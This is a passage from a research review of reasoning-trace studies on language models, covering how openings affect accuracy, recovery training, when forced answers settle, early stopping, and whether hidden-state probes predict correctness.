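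If doubt helps models recover, adding it by hand might help too. Sun and colleagues added "wait" and "however" after the openings of failed attempts, and accuracy recovered by at most 9.2 points. Von Recum and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the kind of interruption. On the logic problems, they added "Wait" after an interruption 10% of the way through. This raised the share of problems passed by 20.5 points when the interruption was about an unrelated topic, but by only 0.9 points when it was a wrong step. The word seems to help models leave an obvious digression more than it helps them find a mistake.

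### The effect of style

An opening can also change the answer without containing any mistake. In one of von Recum and colleagues' interventions, a second model paraphrased the trace up to the cut. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other interventions, including the false facts. The paraphrasing had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the original models continued in the same confident style. Doubt appeared in 7.6% of the sentences after the cut, compared with 15.3% in ordinary traces. For most models the traces also became much shorter, often by about 60%.

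A single word can have a similar effect. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) forced three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to begin their traces with particular words. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be long and to include checks and changes of approach, while those that began with "To" or "Let" tended to go straight to an answer. Changing the first word or phrase changed accuracy on four sets of mathematics questions by up to 20% and trace length by a factor of up to 5.8.

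The longer style was better for mathematics but not for every kind of question. An 8-billion-parameter model was asked for 66 + 50 in base 7 and, without a forced first word, answered 116. When it had to start with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10 and back, checked the addition, and correctly answered 146. A 1.5-billion-parameter model asked for the capital of Greece answered Athens when it started with "The". When it started with "Okay", it went back and forth for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki.

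Nguyen and colleagues trace this sensitivity to training data. The distilled models learned from a mixture of direct solutions and long traces with backtracking, and nothing in the data indicated why a question had one or the other. The models may therefore have learned to choose a style based on superficial cues.

This experiment avoids the selection problem described above because the researchers chose the first words without regard to how any attempt had ended. A word like "Okay" contains no mathematics, but it affects the answer by making the model more likely to work in a certain way. A reader who looked only for errors in the opening would miss this effect.

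### Training models to recover

Kim and colleagues reduced the influence of a bad opening by training a model to continue from its own failed attempts. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 7,500 MATH training questions and selected the 2,147 questions that the model got right between 121 and 127 times. For each selected question, they took one wrong attempt and cut it at the point where about half of the continuations would succeed. During training, they rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from these prefixes.

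They compared the result with the original model, a model trained on the same questions without prefixes, and a model trained on an equal number of harder questions. They also tried a simpler version of their method that cuts every wrong attempt at half its length. The table shows accuracy on the 131 test questions, with no prefix and with the first 30% of a wrong or a correct attempt by the same model.

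| Training | No prefix | Wrong attempt | Correct attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 |
| Same questions, no prefixes | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% | 29.6 |
| Harder questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 |
| Failed prefixes, chosen cut | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 |
| Failed prefixes, cut at half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% | 15.6 |

Training on failed prefixes roughly halved the gap between good and bad openings, partly because the trained models gained less from a correct start. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks still rose from 40.6% to 44.5% with the chosen cut, compared with 40.7% for ordinary training on the same questions.

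The model trained on harder questions reached almost the same average, 44.0%, but it depended more on its opening than the original model did. Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they recover from a bad opening, and an early score that works for one may work less well for the other. The experiment covers only one small model and only mathematics, so the benefit for larger models is uncertain.

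Sun and colleagues instead trained models to write better openings. They sampled eight continuations from each opening, rewarded the opening according to how many were right, and updated the model only on the first 15% to 35% of each trace. On AIME 2025, accuracy was up to 18.02% higher than with methods that train on more of the trace. The result suggests that better openings lead to better answers, but training changes the whole model, so some of the gain may have come from improvements later in the trace.

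### Going back to before the mistake

If a mistake in the trace keeps a model from recovering, removing the mistake should help. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 484 wrong attempts at hard mathematics problems by four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. A language model read each attempt and looked for the earliest wrong commitment, meaning an assumption or leap that restricts all the later reasoning. In 89% of the attempts, it found one that was never corrected.

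That figure is probably too high. The judging model had the correct answer and was instructed to identify exactly one such point, although it could also report that there was none. Two people reviewed 100 of the judgments and agreed with 93% of them, but they were checking proposed mistakes rather than searching for mistakes independently. The first fifth of the trace contained 44.4% of the wrong commitments, so more than half came later, where someone reading only the opening could not have seen them.

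The researchers then cut failed traces at different points and sampled new continuations, using the same amount of computation for each kind of cut. The table shows how often these continuations reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut before the wrong commitment | Cut at a later attempt to check or rethink | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
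| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment helped every model, which supports the claim that the mistake itself did harm. But more than 80% of the new continuations still failed. The models often repeated the mistake or made a different one, as one would expect on problems that are hard for them. The comparison also lacks fresh attempts with no prefix, so it does not show whether keeping the sound part of the trace helped.

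Chen and colleagues built a system that predicts where the wrong commitment occurs and restarts from just before it. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for the smallest model, from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 67.0% to 68.5% for the 20-billion-parameter model, but fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for the largest. The system used 31.2% more tokens overall than the four ordinary attempts it started from, so some of the gains may come from extra computation.

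They found that early mistakes were easier to recover from than late ones. When the wrong commitment came in the first fifth of the trace, 16% to 20% of continuations from later points recovered, compared with 10% to 11% when it came in the last fifth. Von Recum and colleagues instead found that early interventions did more damage. The results probably differ because of the text around the error. A correct trace contains more useful work as it goes on, so an error inserted near the end can do little harm. In a failed trace, a late mistake leaves the model little room to correct it before answering.

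### Continuing or starting again

A system that has written a doubtful opening can continue from it or discard it and start again. Bulut compared the two at equal token cost:

advantage of the prefix = success rate of continuing from t tokens with B more − success rate of a restart with t + B tokens

For example, if the prefix is 4,096 tokens long and the model gets 1,024 more to finish, the restart gets 5,120. Bulut tested this on 89 MATH problems with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, for 178 cases in total. He cut each trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens. Restarts had between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, and Bulut estimated the success rates for totals between the measured ones.

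Ministral-3's apparent breakthroughs midway through its traces resulted from a token limit on continuations. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, continuations suddenly began to succeed at the point where the rest of the solution could fit. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace.

Success depended on the prefix in only one of the 178 cases. To count, a case needed at least 75% of continuations to succeed, the prefix to have an advantage of at least 50 points, and a restart with 4,096 tokens to fail to solve the problem. The effect may be more common than one in 178, because in 84 cases the model never met the standard for solving the problem from any cut. In another 43, it could already solve the problem from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer, which left little for a longer prefix to add.

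Long prefixes were still useful. In 13 of Ministral-3's cases, continuations succeeded reliably only from the last cut. Nine of these allowed an exact comparison between continuing and restarting with the same number of tokens, and continuing had the higher success rate in all nine, by a median of 31 points. But restarting with the largest measured budget also reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cases. The prefix mostly saved tokens on problems that the model could also solve from the beginning.

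These results do not contradict the harm found by Luo and colleagues, because Bulut looked for valuable prefixes rather than damaging ones. Bulut included the 13 cases because continuations from them had succeeded, so the nine wins do not mean that a system should continue from a bad opening. A matching test for harm would take prefixes from failed attempts and measure how often restarting beats continuing from them with equal compute.

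Whether a restart can help also depends on the model. On the problems in Bulut's last and largest group that the model could not already solve from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 solved 10% to 12% regardless of how many tokens it had. Discarding a bad opening therefore uses more tokens but leaves Ministral-3 with a good chance of success, while a fresh attempt by Gemma-4 would usually fail too.

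## When does the model settle on its answer?

Forcing the model to answer at several points along a trace shows when its answer stops changing. If the answer rarely changed after the opening, an early forced answer would predict the final one very well. Published results look contradictory. In one study the answer changed in only a third of cases, while in another fewer than one in twenty of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step.

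### Following the answer through a trace

The experimenter lets the model finish its trace, then splits the text into sentences or equal parts. To get the first forced answer, the experimenter takes the text up to the first cut, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and often writes the beginning of the answer so that only the answer itself can follow. The experimenter then repeats this with longer and longer prefixes until the trace is complete. A forced answer with no reasoning serves as the starting point.

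*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K. One singer's record sold ten times as many copies as another's, and together they sold 88,000. The question asks for the smaller number. The first two forced answers are 1,000 and 8,800, both wrong. Around the point where the trace divides 88,000 by 11, the answer changes to the correct 8,000, and it stays there while the model checks its work.

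Liu and Wang summarize each trace by the point after which the answer never changes. If that point is the seventh of ten sentences, the convergence ratio is 0.7. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also count how often the answer changes. Forced answers tend to flicker, for example from C to B and back to C within a few sentences, so the paper smooths the count by including a change only if the new answer lasts for several sentences. On mathematics problems, smoothing reduced the average number of changes for Qwen3-4B from 7.15 to 1.64.

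Both measures need the complete trace. While the model is still writing, nobody can tell whether the latest answer is the last one.

### How early answers stop changing

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages combine four tasks whose results differ widely. The table gives the unsmoothed results for the same model.

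| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Four-option questions | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 42.6% |

The first three tasks had 1,000 examples each and mathematics had 500, so the average is a poor guide to mathematics, where the answer changed in about 80% of traces. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer even more often, in at least 90% of the mathematics traces.

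The same contrast appeared when Qwen3-4B had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 14.6 points on the four-option questions and by 60.3 points on mathematics. It is fair to say that the model decides early when choosing a tool, but not when solving a mathematics problem.

Liu and Wang found a similar ordering with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the convergence ratio was most often near 0, so the model needed almost no reasoning to reach its final answer. The ratio was most often around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH, and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. Larger models generally settled on an answer earlier.

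Ballon and colleagues measured the accuracy of five open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, at each tenth of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions with up to ten options, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the trace, so the later text mattered even on multiple-choice questions.

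Another experiment tested whether the models were using the content of the trace or just benefiting from a longer input. The full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Random tokens of the same length changed it by at most about 4 points in either direction. A trace from a different question added at most 3 points and sometimes lowered accuracy by as much as 18. Shuffling the tokens of the original trace left a gain of 0.3 to 10.8 points, perhaps because the right answer's key terms were still there. Most of the benefit therefore came from coherent work on the question.

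### Why some models cannot answer after the first step

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) ran the test on two small Qwen 2.5 models, which write a short worked solution rather than a long reasoning trace. Each model solved 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia asked for the final answer after every step. The table shows how often that answer was right.

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
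|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

Of the attempts that ended correctly, only 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one already gave the right answer after the first step, or about four attempts per model.

Garcia disagrees with Datta and colleagues partly because Garcia counted early answers that were right, whereas they counted answers that stayed the same. A model that gives the same wrong answer from start to finish settles immediately by their measure but never succeeds by Garcia's.

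The form of the question matters too. A guess can easily be right on a four-option question, but it almost never produces the right number in a word problem. But the models also did better than guessing. They scored at least 40% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning, while guessing among its ten options would succeed 10% of the time. They could evidently recall many answers or recognize them among the options. GSM8K problems use invented quantities, so there is usually nothing to recall.

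Prefixes also differ in how much of the solution they contain. The first step of a short GSM8K solution is one of several lines of arithmetic, and the answer depends on lines the model has not yet written. A reasoning model may solve the whole problem in the first half of its trace and spend the rest checking. The first 60% of such a trace can therefore include a complete solution, while the first 5% contains little more than a restatement of the question.

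The results on mathematics agree fairly well. Garcia's models lost 54.5 and 47.5 points when they answered without reasoning, and Qwen3-4B lost 60.3.

### Settled answers that are wrong

Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The answer never changed in 39.2% of the traces, but accuracy was only 5.2%. Even if all the correct answers were among the unchanged ones, at least 34% of the traces kept the same wrong answer from beginning to end.

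An answer can also look settled when it is not. Liu and Wang tried stopping a model as soon as ten sentences in a row had produced the same forced answer. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Question set | Accuracy with full trace | Accuracy with early stopping | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
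| MATH | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

On AIME, the number of correct answers fell from 22 out of 30 to 4. Ten sentences are a small part of a trace that averages about 8,500 tokens, and a model can easily repeat a poor guess ten times while it is still setting up the problem. (The GPQA-Diamond result is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a problem with the format of the answers may have caused some of that loss.)

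Stopping early helped on NaturalQuestions because further reasoning sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. For example, when asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, the model considered the correct answer, Moira Kelly, but rejected it and settled on Julie Kavner.

A system could instead stop when the model is confident in its forced answer. Measurements by Ballon and colleagues suggest that a fixed confidence threshold would be risky. The probability of the model's preferred option rose along the trace whether that option was right or wrong. Early in the trace, confidence was higher for right answers by 5 to 15 points on GPQA-Diamond and 10 to 30 points on MMLU-Pro, but for most models the difference nearly disappeared by the end. Late in the trace, a confident answer is therefore not much more likely to be right than a slightly less confident one.

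Datta and colleagues had more success with a probe trained to predict whether the current answer would match the final one. On mathematics, using the probe to stop early saved 41% of Qwen3-4B's tokens and lost 2.6 points, while stopping at random saved 47% and lost 21.8 points. Because the probe was trained to predict a match whether or not the final answer was correct, it could learn when to stop without learning to recognize correct answers.

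### Rescuing a failing attempt with a stronger model

If a partial trace leads one model to a wrong answer, a stronger model might still use it successfully. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces from four models, kept those whose forced answer was wrong, and gave them to another model, usually a stronger one. The second model either answered immediately or continued reasoning first. The ranges below cover the pairs of models tested on GPQA-Diamond.

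| Second model's answer | Prefix is first 20% | Prefix is first 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answering immediately | 21–34% | 16–25% |
| Right, after more reasoning | 43–68% | 26–50% |
| Same wrong answer, answering immediately | 28–51% | 50–66% |
| Same wrong answer, after more reasoning | 15–33% | 30–57% |

Letting the second model continue raised the share of correct answers by 17.5 to 36.6 percentage points, averaged over all the cuts. Because both conditions used the same prefixes, this gain shows that a wrong forced answer often comes from a prefix that can still lead to a correct one.

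The decline in the rescue rate between the 20% point and the 80% point is harder to interpret. At 20%, a wrong forced answer may be to a question that the first model would have gone on to solve by itself. By 80%, many of those questions have dropped out of the test, and the remaining ones are harder. A long wrong prefix may well mislead the second model, as the repeated wrong answers suggest, but harder questions would also lower the rescue rate. Separating the two effects would require the second model's results on the same questions without a prefix.

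### The first complete solution

Several studies find that the first solution in a trace is usually as good as anything that follows, but this does not mean that the first few hundred tokens decide the answer. In the counting problem from the first section, the first complete solution ends at 37, well over halfway through the trace. The first steps that Liao and colleagues studied could also contain a full solution.

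Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first solution in each trace with the later ones, for five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. They left out the cases in which both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, the remaining cases divided as follows:

- In 79.1%, both the first solution and the later ones were wrong.
- In 15.5%, the first solution was right and the later ones led to a wrong answer.
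- In 5.4%, the first solution was wrong and the later ones corrected it.

Later solutions corrected about 6% of the wrong first solutions (5.4 out of 84.5). The figure ranged from 1% to 8% across all the models and both question sets. A wrong first solution is therefore a strong sign of a wrong final answer in these models.

The 15.5% is not the chance that further reasoning will turn a correct first solution into a wrong final answer. Calculating that chance requires the cases that Jiang and colleagues left out. They report an overall accuracy of 61.1% for the same model on AIME 2025. If that accuracy applies to these traces, about 65% of the first solutions were correct, and later reasoning led to a wrong final answer in about one in ten of those cases. Stopping at the first solution would then have raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

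Jiang and colleagues built a system that tries to stop there. It asks the model for an answer using four wordings, with 12 samples of each, and stops when all four wordings favor the same answer and at least 60% of the samples for each wording agree. This test is much stricter than requiring ten identical answers to one wording. On AIME 2025, the system raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.1% to 63.3% with half the tokens. It also steers the model away from likely errors during the first solution, so stopping early may account for only part of the gain.

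In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) estimate a much larger loss from continuing too long. They forced the model to answer after every line of the trace and looked for the earliest prefix that gave the right answer. On AIME 2025, 58.3% of Qwen3's full traces gave the right answer, but 91.7% had at least one prefix that did. In a third of the attempts, then, the model could have answered correctly earlier but finished with a wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the two figures were 55.8% and 77.9%.

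The higher figures can't be achieved in practice, because finding the best place to stop requires the answer key. They also include lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently at four points on a four-option question would be right at least once 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and Qwen3's GPQA-Diamond traces had about 125 lines. Forced answers along one trace are far from independent, but they change often enough for luck to matter.

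Caldarella and colleagues argue against lucky guessing as the explanation, using results from questions about images. The models later lost the right answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved at some point, and on 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses should make such losses more common on multiple-choice questions. The argument is reasonable, but the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. The AIME result is more convincing than the GPQA-Diamond one because a random guess at a number from 0 to 999 would almost never be right. However, an AIME trace mentions many numbers, and a model forced to answer early may happen to pick the right one before it has any good reason to.

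### What a forced answer can miss

A forced answer may simply repeat the last answer-like statement in the text. Garcia tested this by giving models correct worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer in 63% of cases, Qwen 2.5-7B in 100%, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 98%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in only 1%. When Garcia removed the answer line, a model found the right answer in 58% of cases, compared with 6% from the question alone, so inability to follow the working doesn't fully explain the errors.

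A stable run of forced answers therefore may not mean that the model has settled. Once a trace has stated "8,000", a small model may keep returning 8,000 because the number is already in the trace, even if further reasoning would lead to a different answer. The effect may be weaker in ordinary traces, because partial traces often lack the formal last line that the artificial solutions had.

The wording of the interruption can also matter. Caldarella and colleagues ended each prefix with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which may encourage a guess. Ballon and colleagues told the Qwen3 models that time was limited, then repeated the test without that sentence and found the same overall pattern. Their method still failed in one case, because Qwen3-8B often tried to put its answer in a mathematical box instead of writing a single letter, which biased the recorded answer toward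 A. Its measured accuracy dropped between the 90% point and the end of the trace, where the reasoning was complete and a normal answer should have been easiest to obtain.

If the model can write a long answer after its reasoning block is closed, it may continue reasoning there, and the experimenter will credit the prefix with steps that came after it. Ballon and colleagues avoided this by recording only one token. But a model with a sound plan and two calculations left cannot do them in one token, so its forced answer will probably be wrong.

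So an attempt can be very likely to succeed long before its forced answer is right, as when Bulut's models needed a prefix of only a few tokens.

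## Can the model's internal states reveal the outcome in the first tokens?

A forced answer measures only what the model can already state. The hidden states might show that an attempt is heading toward a correct answer before the model can state one. David's AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens is the most striking evidence for this. Bulut obtained almost the same figure on public data, then found that the probe did no better than chance at comparing attempts at the same question. Other probes do well later in the trace, or before it starts, but their controls for difficulty vary.

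### How to build a correctness probe

A researcher first has a model answer many questions and marks each attempt right or wrong. The rest takes four steps:

1. Pick a position, such as the fourth token of the trace, and record the hidden state there for every attempt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer.
2. Compress the lists. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the recorded states differ most, and a state's positions along the first 128 or so directions replace the original numbers.
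3. Fit a logistic regression, the weighted sum p = σ(w · h + b), to about 80% of the attempts.
4. Score the remaining attempts and compute the AUROC.

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimize

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + c‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened, and the second penalizes large weights. Without compression or a penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights could separate 1,200 training attempts perfectly even if their labels were random, and it would then fail on new ones.

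If two attempts at a question begin with the same four tokens, the model computes the same hidden states for both through the fourth token. A probe that reads those states must therefore give both attempts the same score, however well it is fitted.

### A strong signal after four tokens

David drew 750 easy problems (levels 1 and 2) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5) from MATH. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each problem once. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%, and the AUROC stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first 100 tokens. A baseline that combined the model's uncertainty about the next token with the length of the prefix had an AUROC of at most 0.59.

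David concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success almost immediately. Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation for much of this result. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so easy problems account for about 73% of its correct answers and 18% of its wrong ones. Scoring every easy problem 1 and every hard problem 0 would give an AUROC of ½ + (0.73 − 0.18)/2, or 0.77. Leaving out level 3 made the contrast between easy and hard problems sharper than it would be in the full set.

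The probe detected more than this grouping. Among easy problems alone, its AUROC was 0.77 after four tokens and 0.84 after 32. Among hard problems, it was 0.72 after four tokens and 0.76 after 32. But problems in the same group differ in topic and in how hard they are for the model, and David had only one attempt per problem, so could not compare attempts at the same problem.

A separate problem is that David stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Of the 1,500 attempts, 566 reached that limit. The paper does not explain how David labelled attempts that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If all 566 counted as wrong, they would make up about nine in ten of Qwen3-8B's roughly 620 failures.

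Many of the attempts seem to have been cut off at the 512-token limit. Wrong answers were more common among attempts that lasted beyond 256 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the hard problems was only about half the 61.1% that Jiang and colleagues measured for it on AIME 2025, where the questions are generally harder. "Correct" may therefore partly mean "finished within 512 tokens", and the probe may partly predict how long the solution will be. The early AUROC stayed above 0.84 in a check on long traces only, but the same limit applied there.

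### The same probe within questions

Bulut made the missing comparison using public data with 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. He ran the recorded text through the model again to obtain the hidden states and followed David's method closely. For the pooled AUROC, he used eight attempts per problem. For the within-question AUROC, he used all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. These 22 problems accounted for 94% of all failures.

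| Tokens seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.466–0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 (0.461–0.502) |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 (0.467–0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 (0.494–0.555) |
| 64 | 0.582 | 0.481 (0.451–0.510) |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 (0.491–0.542) |
| 192 | 0.572 | 0.499 (0.466–0.525) |
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.530 (0.476–0.591) |
| 384 | 0.547 | 0.509 (0.482–0.537) |
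| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 (0.468–0.526) |

The within-question figure is consistent with guessing at all ten positions. The comparison covers 5,632 attempts, so the intervals are narrow and the result can't be put down to a small sample. The averages give more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting every right-wrong pair equally instead gives 0.515 at four tokens, with an upper limit of 0.562. For this model and these problems, the pooled 0.849 came almost entirely from differences between questions.

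The pooled AUROC also falls quickly, and by token 16 it is no longer clearly above chance. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the prompt, which is still present in the first hidden states but fades as the model writes. David's AUROC did not fall this way, so the reconstruction matches the headline figure but not the rest of the curve.

The token limits could explain the difference. Any sign that a solution will be long remains useful throughout the trace when the limit is 512 tokens, but such signs matter much less when it is 32,000. The training data could also explain it, because about 87% of the attempts in Bulut's data came from 22 problems, which gave the probe few examples of what makes a question hard. The two studies also used different models, and Bulut computed the hidden states with a compressed 4-bit copy, which may have obscured a weak signal.

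### The signal that remains

After reporting the main results, Bulut looked for a weaker signal that a probe trained on many questions might miss. He subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden state of each attempt at that problem. This removes most of the information that identifies the question, and it can be done without an answer key. He then trained the probe on some problems and tested it on others.

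The within-question AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, rose to 0.556 at token 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, so even token 32, the best of the ten positions, was only slightly better than chance could produce.

He also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At four tokens, three probes stood out, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. On the first two of these problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones. The model sometimes answered with almost no reasoning, and its first words already showed when it would do so. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a trace's first word can switch a model between a direct answer and a long solution.

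On the third problem, right and wrong attempts had similar lengths, so their content may have differed from the start. However, shuffling the labels produced AUROCs as high as 0.76 on single problems, so an AUROC of 0.78 is weak evidence.

Together the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and the problems with the most failures showed no signal. A system that used such a probe could catch occasional failures on problems the model usually solves, but it would miss most failures on hard ones.

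### Why the pre-registered test leaves room for an effect

In a test whose rules he fixed in advance, Bulut compared early signals with a question-only baseline, using the 89 MATH problems and two small models from his restart experiment. Each model attempted each problem once, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Bulut kept 17 problems for a single final evaluation and would count early signals as informative only if the 95% interval for their gain in AUROC excluded zero. The gain was +0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167, so the signals did not meet this criterion.

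A gain of 0.10 would be useful in practice, and it is well inside that interval. The final evaluation has so few attempts that chance alone can change the results a lot. In one variant, Bulut removed the difficulty label from the question-only baseline, and its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91 even though it had less information. Adding early signals then lowered the AUROC to 0.88.

The test also had little room to detect an improvement. For Gemma-4, the question-only baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so only Ministral-3 could show a gain. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but 17 attempts are far too few to support a conclusion.

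A second outcome was whether the model could solve the problem from scratch with 4,096 tokens. Here early signals lowered the AUROC by 0.090, and the interval again included zero. Bulut later tried four other cut-offs, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and found no clear gain at any.

This test used only summary statistics as early signals, and a probe on the full hidden state could draw on more information. The reconstruction with 256 attempts per problem is therefore stronger evidence against David's interpretation than this test is.

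### Probes that run before the first token

If a probe at four tokens mainly detects difficulty, a probe applied before the model writes anything should do about as well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. This equals David's figure, although the model and questions were different.

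Two control predictors were based on the question's text. One used word frequencies and had an AUROC of 0.64, and the other used only the question's length and had an AUROC of 0.61. The hidden state therefore contains more information about the model's chances of success than these simple text features do. It cannot contain information about how a particular attempt went, because the model had not started one yet.

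The study also confirms that human difficulty labels, which Bulut's baseline relied on, miss some of what makes a question hard for a particular model. On about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results, the researchers trained one probe to predict those scores and another to predict the model's own success rate. The second probe predicted the model's performance better than the human scores did.

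Longer reasoning made outcomes harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the accuracy of its majority vote over five attempts rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the hidden states may still contain some of the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

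In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, before and during the solution, whether the answer would be right. They used two ordinary models that write short solutions. Each model made one attempt per question, choosing the most likely token at each step. As a control, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to make the same prediction from the words alone. Half of the attempts in each set were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

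| Model and question set | BERT, question only | Probe, before writing | Probe, after 20% | Probe, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 75.9% |
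| Mistral-7B, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 68.4% | 71.4% |

Before the model began to write, the probe beat BERT in all six cases. Each test set had 1,000 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The comparison with BERT controls for the wording of the question, but BERT is much weaker than the models under study and may not detect what makes a problem hard for them.

A better control is the probe's accuracy before the model starts writing. The first fifth of the solution raised that accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The comparison slightly favors the probe before writing, because the researchers chose the layer that worked best at that point and used it throughout. Even so, the small gain suggests that a probe early in the solution gets most of its information from the question.

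The largest late gain, for Mistral-7B on AQuA, may have occurred because AQuA is multiple choice and failed attempts often included a statement that the result matched none of the options. This study also stopped solutions at 512 tokens. Llama's Olympiad solutions averaged 402 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit, and the labels may partly reflect length, as they may in David's data.

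### Probes at the first step and at intermediate answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a probe at the end of the first written step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.787 (interval 0.634 to 0.840), compared with 0.59 for a word-frequency classifier given the text of the same step. The researchers infer that the model detects its errors but conceals them. However, the probe could have done better because the hidden state also represents the question, which the text classifier was not given.

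The study also compared attempts at the same problem, but only by applying the probe to complete traces. Each model made five attempts at 50 problems, and 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts. In four non-reasoning models, wrong attempts had higher error scores on average, though the difference was very small in one. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, right attempts had slightly higher error scores on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

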